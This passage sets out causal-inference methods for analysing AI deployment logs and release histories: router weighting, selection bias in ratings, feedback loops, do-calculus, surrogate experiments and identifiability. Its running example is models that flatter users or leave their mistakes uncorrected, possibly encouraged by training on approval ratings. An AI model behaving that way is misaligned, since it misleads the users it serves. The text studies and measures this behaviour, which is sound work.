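OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. The router also sent the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to particular models (OpenAI, 2025). The head of ChatGPT said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that safety routing worked message by message. A log with one model name per conversation would therefore be wrong for some replies. By March 2026, automatic switching was a setting in paid accounts, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), so whether the router was used also depended partly on the user's choice.

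Suppose a log contains 1,000 prompts, each containing a mistake, and half the mistakes are obvious and half subtle. A router sends 20% of the obvious mistakes and 80% of the subtle ones to a large model, and the rest to a small model. The large model misses 5% of the obvious mistakes and 25% of the subtle ones it receives, while the small model misses 10% and 40%. In the raw log the large model looks worse, with 105 misses in 500 prompts (21%) against 80 in 500 (16%) for the small model.

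If the logs record the router's probabilities, the analyst can weight each conversation by one divided by the probability of the choice the router made. The large model's 5 missed obvious mistakes then count as 25 and its 100 missed subtle ones as 125, for a total of 150 in 1,000, or 15%. The same calculation gives 25% for the small model.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, combine this weighting with a prediction of each model's outcome:

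Ŷ_q(v) = r_v(q) + I_v (y − r_v(q)) / p(v | q).

Here r_v(q) is the predicted outcome of model v on prompt q, p(v | q) is the probability that the prompt goes to v, and I_v is 1 if v answered and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts from the prediction and corrects it wherever the log has a real outcome. Suppose the large model misses 25% of subtle mistakes, but the predicted rate is 10%. Over 500 such prompts, the predicted total is 50 misses. The model answered 400 of them and missed 100, compared with a predicted 40. Dividing the excess of 60 by 0.8, the probability that such a prompt goes to the large model, gives a correction of 75. The corrected total is 125 misses in 500, or 25%. The method is called *doubly robust* because it gives the right answer in large samples if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

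Tsiourvas and colleagues found that ignoring how the log was produced gave inaccurate estimates and much worse routing. Their correction assumes that the log records every confounder and that positivity holds, meaning that every kind of message had some chance of going to each model. For a router, the developer can meet the first assumption by storing every input the router used. A fixed rule that sends all messages of one kind to one model violates positivity, but the developer could fix this by routing a small share of messages at random. Users' own choices are harder to correct for, because nobody knows their probabilities or all the reasons behind them.

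### When only some conversations are kept or rated

The way a company samples its logs can distort the data. One method in *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for summarising Claude conversations, draws replies at random and then keeps one per conversation. If the sample is a small share of all replies, a conversation with ten replies is nearly ten times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. The data also exclude business customers on the Teams and Enterprise plans.

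Ratings are a much more selective sample, and very different levels of satisfaction can produce the same log. Suppose 10,000 conversations receive 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. If satisfied users rate 1.25% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%, then 80% of the conversations were satisfactory. If the rates are 2% and 4%, half were. If everyone rates 3% of the time, only a third were.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped conversations by topic, with only weak assumptions about who responds, were still off by 22 to 33 points. Adding a prior assumption about response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. They argue that an operator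 can get the information needed to set this prior from the feedback channel itself. But the channel shows 100 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down in all three cases above, so the prior must also include an assumption about how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to respond.

A change in which conversations people rate can also look like a trend in model behaviour. Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 rated conversations to study the period from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of two new models. They declined to attribute the rise to the models. One alternative explanation they offer is that better models have fewer ordinary failures for people to complain about. For example, if 100 rated conversations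 a month involve flattery and the number about plain failures falls from 900 to 400, the share with flattery doubles from 10% to 20% even though the model flatters as often as before.

An analyst who studies only rated conversations is holding fixed a collider in the graph: the decision to rate, which both warmth and failure influence. This can bias even a randomised trial. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 conversations in which the user makes a mistake to each of two models. The old model leaves 200 mistakes uncorrected and the new one leaves 300. Users rate 10% of the replies, except that the new model corrects people so warmly that they rate 20% of its corrections. The old model then has 80 rated corrections and 20 rated failures, a failure rate of 20%. The new model has 140 rated corrections and 30 rated failures, a rate of 17.6%, so it appears better even though it fails 50%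 more often across all conversations.

### Identification under systematic selection

Lee, Ghassami and Shpitser (2024), in *A General Identification Algorithm For Data Fusion Problems Under Systematic Selection*, consider a related problem, in which people are not selected at random into an experiment or an observational dataset. In their example, school records and a randomised experiment gave significantly different effects of class size on test scores in New York, probably because they covered different kinds of pupils. Earlier fusion algorithms took the datasets as given, but Lee and colleagues add a variable S to the graph. S determines, for each unit, whether the treatment is set from outside and to what value. They distinguish three situations by what influences S.

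| Selection into the trial or the log | What influences it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | No other variable in the graph | The developer picks trial users by lot |
| At random | Only recorded variables | The trial takes more paying users, and the log records who pays |
| Not at random | Unrecorded variables that also affect the outcome | Experts volunteer for the trial, and they make subtler mistakes |

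After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned an opt-in test phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. That phase would probably belong in the last row.

If the data record every variable in the graph, identifying the effect requires only that each variable that affects the outcome once the treatment is set was left to its natural causes in at least one dataset. The effect is then a sum of products of the factors P(variable | its direct causes), each taken from such a dataset.

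For graphs with unrecorded variables, Lee and colleagues give an algorithm called SS-ID. It sorts the relevant variables into groups linked by unmeasured common causes and tries to calculate each group's response to its causes. The algorithm stops if every dataset involves an intervention on at least one variable in the group. Otherwise it tries the observational data first, then the experimental data. If selection shares unmeasured causes with the group, it checks whether entry into an experiment can still serve as a clean source of variation.

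The last check is needed because correcting for selection first and confounding second can miss a valid answer. Suppose two unrecorded traits matter, curiosity about new features and expertise. Curiosity affects who joins a trial and which model people would otherwise choose, but not whether their mistakes go uncorrected. Expertise affects the choice of model and the outcome, but not who joins. The data are not enough to determine how choices and outcomes would be distributed if nobody had joined the trial, so the first step of the two-step method fails. But P(y | do(v)) is still the rate of uncorrected mistakes among trial users assigned to version v, because the people who joined do not differ from those who did not in anything that affects the outcome.

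Lee and colleagues proved that every formula SS-ID returns is correct and that most of the ways it can fail imply that the effect is not identified. They conjecture that the remaining ways do too. Their framework also places every unit in one of the datasets, but a conversation that the developer deleted is in none of them, so handling it requires a further assumption about missing data.

### When ratings train the next model

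SS-ID, d-separation and the adjustment formula in the form given earlier all require a graph without loops, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Approval ratings create a loop because the version affects the replies, the replies affect the ratings, and the ratings are used to train the version. The GPT-5 router was also part of a loop, because OpenAI continuously trained it on users' preferences and on when they switched models.

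Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general, which is some evidence that such a loop might increase distortion. However, they also used a standard *preference model*, a model trained to predict which reply people would prefer, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This did not substantially change the rate of replies with potential for distortion. The danger may therefore depend on whether a developer trains on raw ratings or on a preference model that also rewards honesty.

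Users also adapt to the model. Suppose a model trained without ratings leaves 10% of mistakes uncorrected, and training on ratings adds one percentage point for every five percentage points in the share of raters who prefer agreement. If that share is 50%, the first model trained on ratings leaves 20% uncorrected. Suppose also that each point above 10% drives away enough users who want correction to raise the share by one point. The share rises to 60%, and the next model leaves 22% uncorrected. The one after that leaves 22.4%, and later models approach 22.5%. The effect of the ratings is 10 points among the original users and 12.5 points once users and models have adjusted to each other, so the developer has to decide which effect to estimate.

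Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of process, in which deploying a model changes the data it later faces, in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to each deployment and the training objective is well behaved enough. A stable model need not be the best one to deploy, because a different model might have produced a better population of users.

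The usual reply to the objection about cycles is to give each variable a date. Version 1 affects the ratings in period 1, those ratings affect version 2, and so on. No arrow points backwards in time, so the unrolled graph is acyclic. To use it, the developer must record when each rating arrived and which training run used it. The developer must also track the mix of users from one release to the next, which the privacy rules above may prevent. The earlier version affects that mix, which in turn affects both later ratings and later model choices. Holding the mix fixed would remove part of the earlier version's effect, so the analyst has to adjust period by period. Eight releases provide only seven transitions, all in a single history, and the analyst can pool them only by assuming that the same mechanism operates at every step.

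The loop also undermines Tsiourvas and colleagues' stated assumption that the outcome of one conversation does not depend on which models other users received. If both groups in a trial supply ratings for training the same next model, each group's ratings affect the replies the other group later receives. To measure the long-run effect, the developer would have to train a separate successor for each group, using only that group's ratings.

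### Which development decisions logs can inform

Frauen and colleagues argue that developers underuse causal methods. They say that developers already use logs to make decisions, and that stating each decision as an intervention shows which assumptions the conclusion needs. They apply this approach to decisions throughout development.

| Decision | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Composing training data | Share of each source | Later performance |
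| Learning from preferences | Pair of replies shown to a rater | Which reply the rater prefers |
| Routing | Model that answers | Quality, less cost |
| Searching for documents before a reply | Number of documents retrieved | Success at the task |
| Wording a prompt | Text of the prompt | User satisfaction |

They think logs can suffice when the recorded context accounts for all confounding, the chance that a label is missing does not depend on what the label would have been, and any automated judge is a valid stand-in for the outcome of interest. The last condition fails if the only scores come from a judge biased towards long replies and there are no human labels to compare them with.

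The case for using deployment logs is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A system can vary its routing, searches and prompts from one message to the next, so an ordinary log may contain thousands of comparisons between different choices. Training data and approval ratings do not vary within one model's log. For training data, Frauen and colleagues suggest learning to predict a model's performance from the share of its training data that comes from each source, which requires models trained on different mixtures.

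Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. They leave open whether the prompt and recorded context are enough to remove confounding, even in routing, and how to identify effects when some choices occur only in a narrow range of contexts. When an effect is not identified, they recommend *partial identification*, which gives a range of possible values, and *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the answer changes as an assumption is weakened.

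For the 10,000 conversations with 300 ratings, the share of satisfactory conversations could be between 1% and 98% if the developer assumes nothing about the unrated ones. If the developer assumes that dissatisfied users are between two and eight times as likely to rate as satisfied users, the range narrows to between 50% and 80%.

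## Do-calculus and experiments on a different variable

Before settling for a range of values, a developer can look for a less obvious formula that gives the effect exactly. *Do-calculus*, introduced in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995), provides algebraic rules for this search. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2023) describes it as an engine with three inputs: the causal quantity wanted, a causal graph and the available datasets. The analyst starts with an expression such as P(y | do(x)) and uses the rules to rewrite it until every remaining term can be computed from those datasets.

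The main dataset below is a *release history*, a company's record of the models it has trained and released, with their training choices and measured behaviour. Identification assumes unlimited data, so the numerical examples use an imaginary company with unlimited releases.

### The three rules

Each rule depends on a d-separation test in a copy of the graph with certain arrows deleted. In the versions below, Y is the outcome, A stands for variables already set by intervention, C for variables only observed, and B for the variable whose role in the formula changes. A and C can be empty.

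Rule 1 adds or drops an observation:

P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c)

if A and C d-separate B from Y once the arrows into A are gone. This is the ordinary test of independence, applied to the world after the intervention. Suppose a developer decides by lot which runs use approval ratings, and the records also show each team's budget for collecting ratings. If the budget could affect the model only by determining whether the team used ratings, the lottery has cut its one connection with the outcome, and the analyst can ignore it. If the same budget also pays for safety data, another route remains open and the rule does not apply.

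Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c)

if A and C d-separate B from Y once the arrows into A and the arrows out of B are gone. Deleting the arrows out of B removes B's own effects. Any connection that remains is a *back-door path*, one that enters B through an arrow. When A and C block all such paths, seeing B take a value is as informative about Y as setting it. In the earlier traffic example, holding the task fixed blocked the only back-door path from model version to outcome. That is why the error rates in the log, taken task by task, could stand in for the rates under an intervention.

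Rule 3 adds or drops an action:

P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c)

if A and C d-separate B from Y once the arrows into A and the arrows into B are gone. The rule applies when setting B makes no difference to Y. For example, adding ratings to a training run cannot change which product the company intended the model for, so P(product | do(ratings)) = P(product).

As an exception to Rule 3, the arrows into a variable in B stay if that variable affects something in C. They stay because an observed consequence of B carries information about B's causes. For example, if we observe that a model's reward favours agreement, its team probably used ratings. We learn something about the team from this, but not if someone else imposed the ratings.

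### The back-door and front-door formulas

Let X be whether a release's reward included approval ratings, Y whether the model leaves a user's mistake uncorrected, and Z the product the release was for. The company records Z, which influences both X and Y. If Z is their only common cause, the derivation takes three lines:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z)

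= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second uses Rule 3, because the ratings do not affect the intended product. The third uses Rule 2, because the product blocks the only back-door path. The result is the adjustment formula from the traffic example, also called the *back-door formula*.

Hünermund and Bareinboim use the effect of a college degree on earnings to show why Z must not contain an effect of X. Adjusting for family background removes confounding, but adjusting for occupation adds bias because occupation is a collider, affected by both the degree and unmeasured factors that also affect pay.

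Now suppose that team aims influence both the use of ratings and other training choices that affect Y. Nobody recorded these aims, so adjusting for them is impossible. However, the company recorded M, whether the *reward model* (the model that scores replies during training) gives higher scores to replies that agree with the user. Suppose also that the ratings affect Y only through M, and that M shares no hidden cause with X or Y. Pearl's derivation for this graph has three parts.

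1. No open back-door path runs from X to M, so Rule 2 gives P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).
2. The back-door path from M to Y runs through X and the hidden aims, and holding X fixed blocks it. The back-door formula therefore gives P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′), where x′ runs over both values of X.
3. Ordinary probability gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x)). Rule 2 replaces the observation m in the first factor with do(m). Rule 3 then drops do(x), because X has no effect on Y once M is set.

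Putting the parts together gives the *front-door formula*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

Suppose half of all releases used ratings. The reward model prefers agreement in 80% of the releases with ratings and 20% of those without. The rates of uncorrected mistakes are as follows.

| | Reward model doesn't prefer agreement | Reward model prefers agreement | All releases in the row |
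|---|---|---|---|
| Without ratings | 21% | 31% | 23% |
| With ratings | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the raw history, ratings appear to lower the error rate by 6 points. To apply the formula, we average each middle column over the two equally common kinds of release, which gives 15% and 25%. The error rate is then 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 25% = 23% with ratings and 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 25% = 17% without them, so ratings raise it by 6 points. They looked beneficial because careful teams, whose models make fewer errors anyway, were more likely to use them.

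Pearl's example takes smoking as X, tar in the lungs as M and cancer as Y, with a hidden gene that might cause both the craving for tobacco and the cancer. He notes that the formula goes against the textbook advice never to adjust for a consequence of the treatment. The formula uses tar, a consequence of smoking, in two stages instead of one.

But the assumptions are demanding. If ratings also make replies shorter, leaving less room for corrections, they affect Y without going through M and the formula is wrong. It is also wrong if careful teams build better reward models in ways that the choice of ratings does not capture.

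### Proving that no formula exists

If the company had never recorded M, the graph would contain only an arrow from X to Y and a two-headed arc between them, which Pearl calls a *bow*. The history would then show only that half of the releases used ratings, with error rates of 17% for those releases and 23% for the others. The world just described fits these figures, and in it the ratings raise the error rate by 6 points. The figures fit equally well with a world in which the hidden aims influence nothing and the ratings lower the error rate by 6 points. Any formula based on the history alone would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be wrong in at least one of them.

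As in the traffic example, one such pair of worlds is enough to prove that the effect is not identified. Pearl observed that adding an arrow or an arc to a graph can prevent identification but never make it possible, because each addition removes an assumption.

Analysts do not have to invent a new pair of models every time, because a pattern in the graph, called a *hedge*, guarantees that a pair exists. A *confounded component* is a set of variables that two-headed arcs connect, either directly or through other members of the set. A hedge consists of two confounded components, one inside the other, with the following properties.

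- The larger component contains at least one of the variables to be set, and the smaller contains none.
- Within each component, every variable's arrows lead down to the same final variables, called the roots.
- The roots are the outcome itself or variables that still affect the outcome after X is set.

In a bow, the hedge's larger component is {X, Y} and its smaller component is {Y}, which is also the root. To find the effect, the analyst needs to know how the smaller component responds when someone sets X. In the data, however, X both affects that component and carries information about its hidden causes, and the analyst cannot separate the effect from the information. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that observational data fail to identify an effect exactly when the graph contains a hedge for it.

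Hedges can be harder to spot than bows. Suppose that the ratings X influence the reward model's preference M, and that both M and the amount of safety data S influence Y. One hidden cause affects both X and S, and another affects both S and M. This graph has no bow, and the history identifies the separate effects of X on M and on S (the latter is zero). But Y depends on the combination of M and S, and the history does not identify how often each combination would occur if the company set the ratings. The effect of X on Y is therefore not identifiable. The hedge consists of {X, M, S} and {M, S}. Pearl gives a graph of this kind as the smallest one without a bow in which an effect is not identifiable.

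### Randomising a filter to learn about the data

When the release history is not enough to estimate the effect of a training change, adding data from an experiment on a different variable may make it possible. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, use the example of estimating cholesterol's effect on heart disease. Researchers cannot set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can assign people to diets. A *surrogate experiment* like this one manipulates a variable other than the one whose effect researchers want to estimate.

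They consider a set of variables Z on which experiments are possible. The effect of X on Y is *z-identifiable* if the graph, the observational distribution and the results of experiments on every subset of Z together determine it uniquely. With no experiments, this reduces to ordinary identification.

A developer may be in a similar position. Let X now be the share of a release's training conversations that carry approval ratings, simplified to high or low. A filter setting W, either strict or loose, affects X by determining which conversations enter the training data. The developer can easily randomise the filter, but the exact share also depends on what users happened to rate and on each team's other choices.

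Two hidden aims confound the historical data. Some teams are keen to learn from users, which influences both the filter they choose and the share they end up with. Some are especially concerned with accuracy, which influences their choice of filter and leads them to take other steps that reduce Y. In addition to the arrows W → X → Y, the graph therefore has an arc between W and X and an arc between W and Y.

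The history alone doesn't identify the effect of X, whether or not the analyst adjusts for W. Without adjustment, an open path runs from X back to W and then through the concern for accuracy to Y. Adjusting for W blocks that path, but W is also a collider between the two hidden aims, so adjusting for it makes them dependent and opens another path. The corresponding hedge has {W, X, Y} as its larger component and {Y} as its smaller one.

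Randomising W solves the problem in two steps.

1. P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(w)). This is Rule 3. With the arrows into X and W deleted, including the arcs, nothing connects W with Y. The filter affects Y only through X, so once X is set, setting W as well changes nothing.
2. P(y | do(x), do(w)) = P(y | x, do(w)). This is Rule 2. With the arrows into W and out of X deleted, nothing connects X with Y, so seeing the share is as good as setting it.

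The result is

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, do(w)) = P(x, y | do(w)) / P(x | do(w)).

To see the size of the errors, suppose half the teams are keen to learn from users and, independently, half are concerned with accuracy. Teams with both aims always choose the loose filter, teams with neither always choose the strict one, and teams with only one aim choose each filter half the time. The chance of a high share starts at 10% and rises by 40 points if the filter is loose and by another 40 if the team is keen to learn from users. The proportion of mistakes a model leaves uncorrected starts at 21%, rises by 6 points if the share is high, and falls by 20 points if the team is concerned with accuracy.

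| Source of the comparison | Low share | High share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release history, unadjusted | 13% | 15% | 2 points |
| Release history, adjusted for the filter | 9.4% | 18.6% | about 9 points |
| Experiment, runs with the strict filter | 11% | 17% | 6 points |
| Experiment, runs with the loose filter | 11% | 17% | 6 points |

The unadjusted history understates the effect by two thirds, and adjusting for the filter overstates it by half. The experiment gives the right answer because teams' concern for accuracy was related to the share only through the filter. When the filter is randomised, teams with a high share are no more concerned with accuracy than the others.

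Bareinboim and Pearl point out that the formula holds for any single value of w. The developer could in principle impose the strict filter on every run and compare runs that still ended up with different shares, but using several settings helps produce enough runs at each share. Here, 30% of runs with the strict filter have a high share, compared with 70% of those with the loose one. If the filter completely determined the share, each setting would produce only one share, and the developer would need a separate setting for each share it wanted to compare.

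Using more than one setting also makes it possible to test the graph. The formula implies that the error rate at a given share is the same whatever the filter, so a reliable difference between the last two rows of the table would show that some assumption is wrong.

#### When the filter experiment fails

Suppose the loose filter also lets in carelessly written conversations, which raise the error rate by another route. The graph then has an arrow from W to Y, and the first step of the derivation fails because setting the filter now changes Y even when the share is fixed. If the extra effect is 4 percentage points, the error rates in the experiment are 11% and 17% with the strict filter but 15% and 21% with the loose one.

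The experiment still gives the effect of setting the share and the filter together, which may be all the developer needs if it intends to fix both. But it does not give the effect of setting the share while teams keep choosing their own filters. Averaging the two results by how often teams choose each filter may give the wrong answer, because teams that choose the loose filter differ from the rest in their concern for accuracy, and the filter may affect their models differently. Checking for hedges is also no longer enough, since the graph of the experiment contains no hedge and yet the effect is not z-identifiable.

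The experiment also fails if X and Y share a hidden cause. For example, teams concerned with accuracy might themselves reduce the share of rated conversations. The second step then fails because randomising the filter does not remove the bow between X and Y. The same problem arises if the two hidden aims are a single aim that influences the filter, the share and the other steps affecting Y. The developer therefore has to defend the claim that the two aims are separate, which the records cannot confirm.

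In this situation the filter is still an *instrumental variable*, a source of random variation in X that affects Y only through X. Pearl notes that the analyst can then calculate bounds on the effect and, if the relationship is linear, the effect itself. In the numbers above, switching from the strict to the loose filter raises the error rate from 12.8% to 15.2% and the chance of a high share by 40 points. If the share has the same effect in every run, that effect is 2.4 / 0.4 = 6 points. This calculation remains valid when X and Y share a hidden cause, but it needs the assumption of a constant effect because the graph alone does not identify the effect.

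A recorded common cause is easier to deal with. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, derive the formula for a graph with such a variable. If C is the product a release is for, and it influences both the share and the error rate, the effect is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, do(w)) P(c).

The analyst conditions on the product c, uses Rule 3 to add do(w) and to remove do(x) from the probability of c, and then uses Rule 2 to turn the remaining do(x) into an observation. The experiment supplies the first factor, and the release history supplies the second, which is the probability of c. With only a few experimental runs, the release history will usually give a better estimate of how common each product is than the experiment would.

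#### The general condition

Pearl showed in 1995 that a surrogate experiment on Z is sufficient to identify the effect of X on Y under two conditions: every directed path from Z to Y passes through X, and the effect of X is identified in the graph without the arrows into Z. Bareinboim and Pearl extended this to sets of variables and proved the converse, so an effect is z-identifiable if and only if the observational data already identify it or some subset of Z meets both conditions.

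They also proved that when observational data do not identify the effect of X on Y, adding experiments only on variables that lie between X and Y does not make it identifiable. For example, if a release history does not identify the effect of the ratings, randomising how strongly the reward model prefers agreement would not make that effect identifiable.

Checking every subset of Z would take exponential time, so the paper gives an algorithm that finds a formula for the effect whenever one exists. In one of the paper's graphs, an experiment on one variable is enough to identify the effect, but a developer who checked the conditions only for two variables together would wrongly conclude that it could not be identified.

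### Combining several experiments

Z-identifiability assumes that the developer has observational data and has experimented on every subset of the variables in Z. Few companies have run all these experiments. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, dropped both requirements. The inputs to *general identifiability* are the effect to be identified, the causal graph and any collection of data sources, with or without an observational one. Each source is the joint distribution of all the variables in the graph, and in an experimental source, experimenters hold some of those variables at chosen values.

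Their main example concerns patients who take one drug for high blood pressure and another for diabetes. One trial has randomised the first drug and another has randomised the second, but no trial has randomised both. The drugs' combined effect on heart disease is still identified in some plausible graphs, because the first drug affects the heart only through blood pressure, which both trials measure.

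Two teams at one company could combine their ablations in the same way. Suppose that a reward team has randomised whether runs use approval ratings (x₁), a data team has randomised whether they include extra safety data (x₂), and both recorded the reward model's preference for agreement (m). The effect of using both ingredients is

P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x₁)) P(y | m, do(x₂)).

Suppose ratings make the reward model prefer agreement in 80% of the reward team's runs. In the data team's runs with safety data, 5% of mistakes go uncorrected when the reward model lacks this preference and 15% when it has it. The predicted rate of uncorrected mistakes for a model trained with both ratings and safety data is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. This prediction holds only if ratings affect the rate solely through the reward model's preference, safety data does not change that preference,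 and no hidden cause affects both the rate and either the preference or the use of ratings.

An experiment that varies two features together does not always identify the effect of varying one alone. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim consider an internet company that runs such an experiment on its site and wants to credit each team with the effect of its own feature. If the first feature also affects the second team's outcome, the second team's effect depends on how common each setting of the first feature would be if nobody interfered with it. The joint experiment measures the outcome at each combination of settings but not these proportions, which observational data could supply.

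#### Solving one component at a time

The general method breaks the problem into confounded components.

1. Remove X from the graph and keep only the outcome and the variables that still affect it.
2. Split these into confounded components.
3. For each component, find the probability of its values when someone sets all the other variables.
4. Multiply these probabilities and sum over every variable except the outcome.

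The front-door formula has this form. Removing X leaves M and Y, with no arc joining them, so each is its own component. {M} gives the factor P(m | x), and {Y} gives the inner sum over x′. In the filter example, removing X leaves only Y. The hedge prevents us from using the history to determine how Y responds, but we can determine it from the experiment on W.

Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022) proved in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* that the effect is identified if and only if, for each component, at least one source determines the component's response by itself and involved no experiment on any variable in the component. Different sources can supply different components, as the two teams' ablations did, but combining sources cannot determine a component that no single source determines. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim call the corresponding obstacle in the graph a *thicket*,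 which is usually a set of overlapping hedges, one for each source that involved no experiment on the component.

This condition assumes that every source covers all the variables. The algorithm calculates each component from conditional probabilities within one source, and these can involve any variable in the graph. The front-door formula, for instance, needs P(y | x′, m), so one dataset must contain the ratings, the reward model's preference and the error rate together. A table of ratings and preferences plus a separate table of preferences and errors would not supply that distribution. Partial tables can also constrain one another in ways that a search through single sources misses, so the effect may still be identifiable when the algorithm fails on them.

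### The correction on positivity

The 2019 definition of general identifiability did not state the assumption that every combination of values has a probability above zero. Kivva and colleagues showed that without this assumption, do-calculus and the algorithm based on it can return formulas that do not determine the effect.

Their counterexample has two treatments and two outcomes. In the running example, suppose that every release has had either both approval ratings and a memory feature or neither. The ratings affect one behaviour, the memory feature affects another, and a hidden cause links the two behaviours. The algorithm classifies the joint effect of the treatments as identified and returns the formula P(y₁ | x₁, x₂) P(y₂ | y₁, x₁, x₂). For a model with the memory feature but without ratings, the terms of this formula are undefined because they condition on a combination that has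 never occurred.

Kivva and colleagues constructed two models that produce identical observational data but different results for this combination. If the company imposed it, the two behaviours would match with probability 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other.

To prove that their algorithm finds every answer, Lee, Correa and Bareinboim constructed pairs of models in which some combinations of values never occur. Adding positivity to the definition excludes such models, so their proof no longer works. Kivva and colleagues therefore supplied a new algorithm and a new proof with positive probabilities throughout.

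In an erratum, Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2022) wrote that the original paper had left positivity implicit, as a standard assumption, and they amended both the definition and the constructed models. They also maintained that their proofs of the formulas' correctness do not rely on positivity. That is hard to reconcile with the counterexample, in which the formula is undefined. With the assumption stated, however, both groups agree about what the theory can establish.

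A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. Kivva and colleagues note that the rules remain valid if every value of the treatments has a positive probability given their recorded direct causes. The company above violates even this assumption if nothing on record influences its choices, because the memory feature without ratings has a probability of zero. Kivva and colleagues add that observed frequencies can also be zero just because a dataset is small. Eight releases with four yes-or-no training choices can cover at most half of the 16 possible combinations.

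### What completeness means

A set of rules is *sound* if it never leads to a wrong formula, and *complete* if it leads to a formula whenever the effect is identified. When Pearl introduced the three rules, he proved that they were sound but left open whether they were complete. Researchers have since proved them complete for several problems in which every source covers all the variables.

| Problem | Available sources | Proof of completeness |
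|---|---|---|
| Ordinary identification | Observational data | Huang and Valtorta, and Shpitser and Pearl, both in 2006 |
| z-identifiability | Observational data and experiments on every subset of Z | Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012 |
| General identifiability | Any collection of observational and experimental data | Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, 2019; corrected in 2022 |
| Conditional general identifiability, which concerns effects within a subgroup | Any collection of observational and experimental data | Kivva and colleagues, 2023 |

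For each of these proofs, researchers took a particular algorithm and showed that it succeeds whenever the effect is identified, and that each of its steps corresponds to the three rules or to ordinary probability. This approach left no general way to decide whether the rules are complete for a problem with no known complete algorithm.

Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, defined completeness without reference to an algorithm. Do-calculus is complete for a class of problems if, for every identified effect in the class, some sequence of the three rules and the standard operations of probability turns the effect into an expression containing only the available distributions. They confirmed that the earlier completeness results for ordinary, general and conditional general identifiability hold under this definition, but completeness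 fails when sources lack some of the variables.

An algorithm is complete only relative to the assumptions in the graph, so when it fails, a stronger assumption might still identify the effect, as linearity did for the filter when X and Y shared a hidden cause. The other remedy is a new experiment. The algorithm of Bareinboim and Pearl can suggest which one to run, because when it fails it returns the part of the graph that prevented identification. For the release history with the filter, that part links W, X and Y through hidden causes, and randomising W removes both of the arcs that connect them.

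## Joining sources that measure different variables

The complete algorithms for combining experiments assume that every source records every variable, but a developer's sources rarely do. Suppose the ablations randomly assign approval ratings to training runs (X) and record whether each model's first reply to a test prompt accepts the user's mistake (Z). No real user continues these conversations, so the ablations don't record how they would have ended. The deployment log records Z and whether the conversation ends with the mistake uncorrected (Y), but it comes from a single released model, so X does not vary. Neither source alone determines the effect of X on Y, but the two together may, because both record Z.

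### The fused formula

Assume that the causal graph is the chain X → Z → Y, with no hidden common causes. The effect then follows in two lines:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P(y | z) P(z | do(x)).

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second uses Rule 3 of do-calculus, which drops an action that makes no difference. Here, how the developer trained the model does not affect Y once the first reply is fixed. The ablations provide P(z | do(x)) and the log provides P(y | z), so no single source has to record both X and Y.

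| | With ratings | Without ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First reply accepts the mistake (ablations) | 60% | 20% |
| Conversation ends uncorrected after acceptance (log) | 30% | 30% |
| Conversation ends uncorrected after correction (log) | 5% | 5% |
| Conversation ends uncorrected overall | 20% | 10% |

With ratings, the share of conversations that end with the mistake uncorrected is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. Without them it is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, so the ratings double that share.

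Survey statisticians make the same assumption when they merge two samples with no members in common, as Shi, Pan and Miao (2021) explain in *Data Integration in Causal Inference*. In *statistical matching*, they pair each person in one sample with a similar person in the other and copy the missing answers across. This is valid only if the variables found only in one sample are independent of those found only in the other, given the variables they share.

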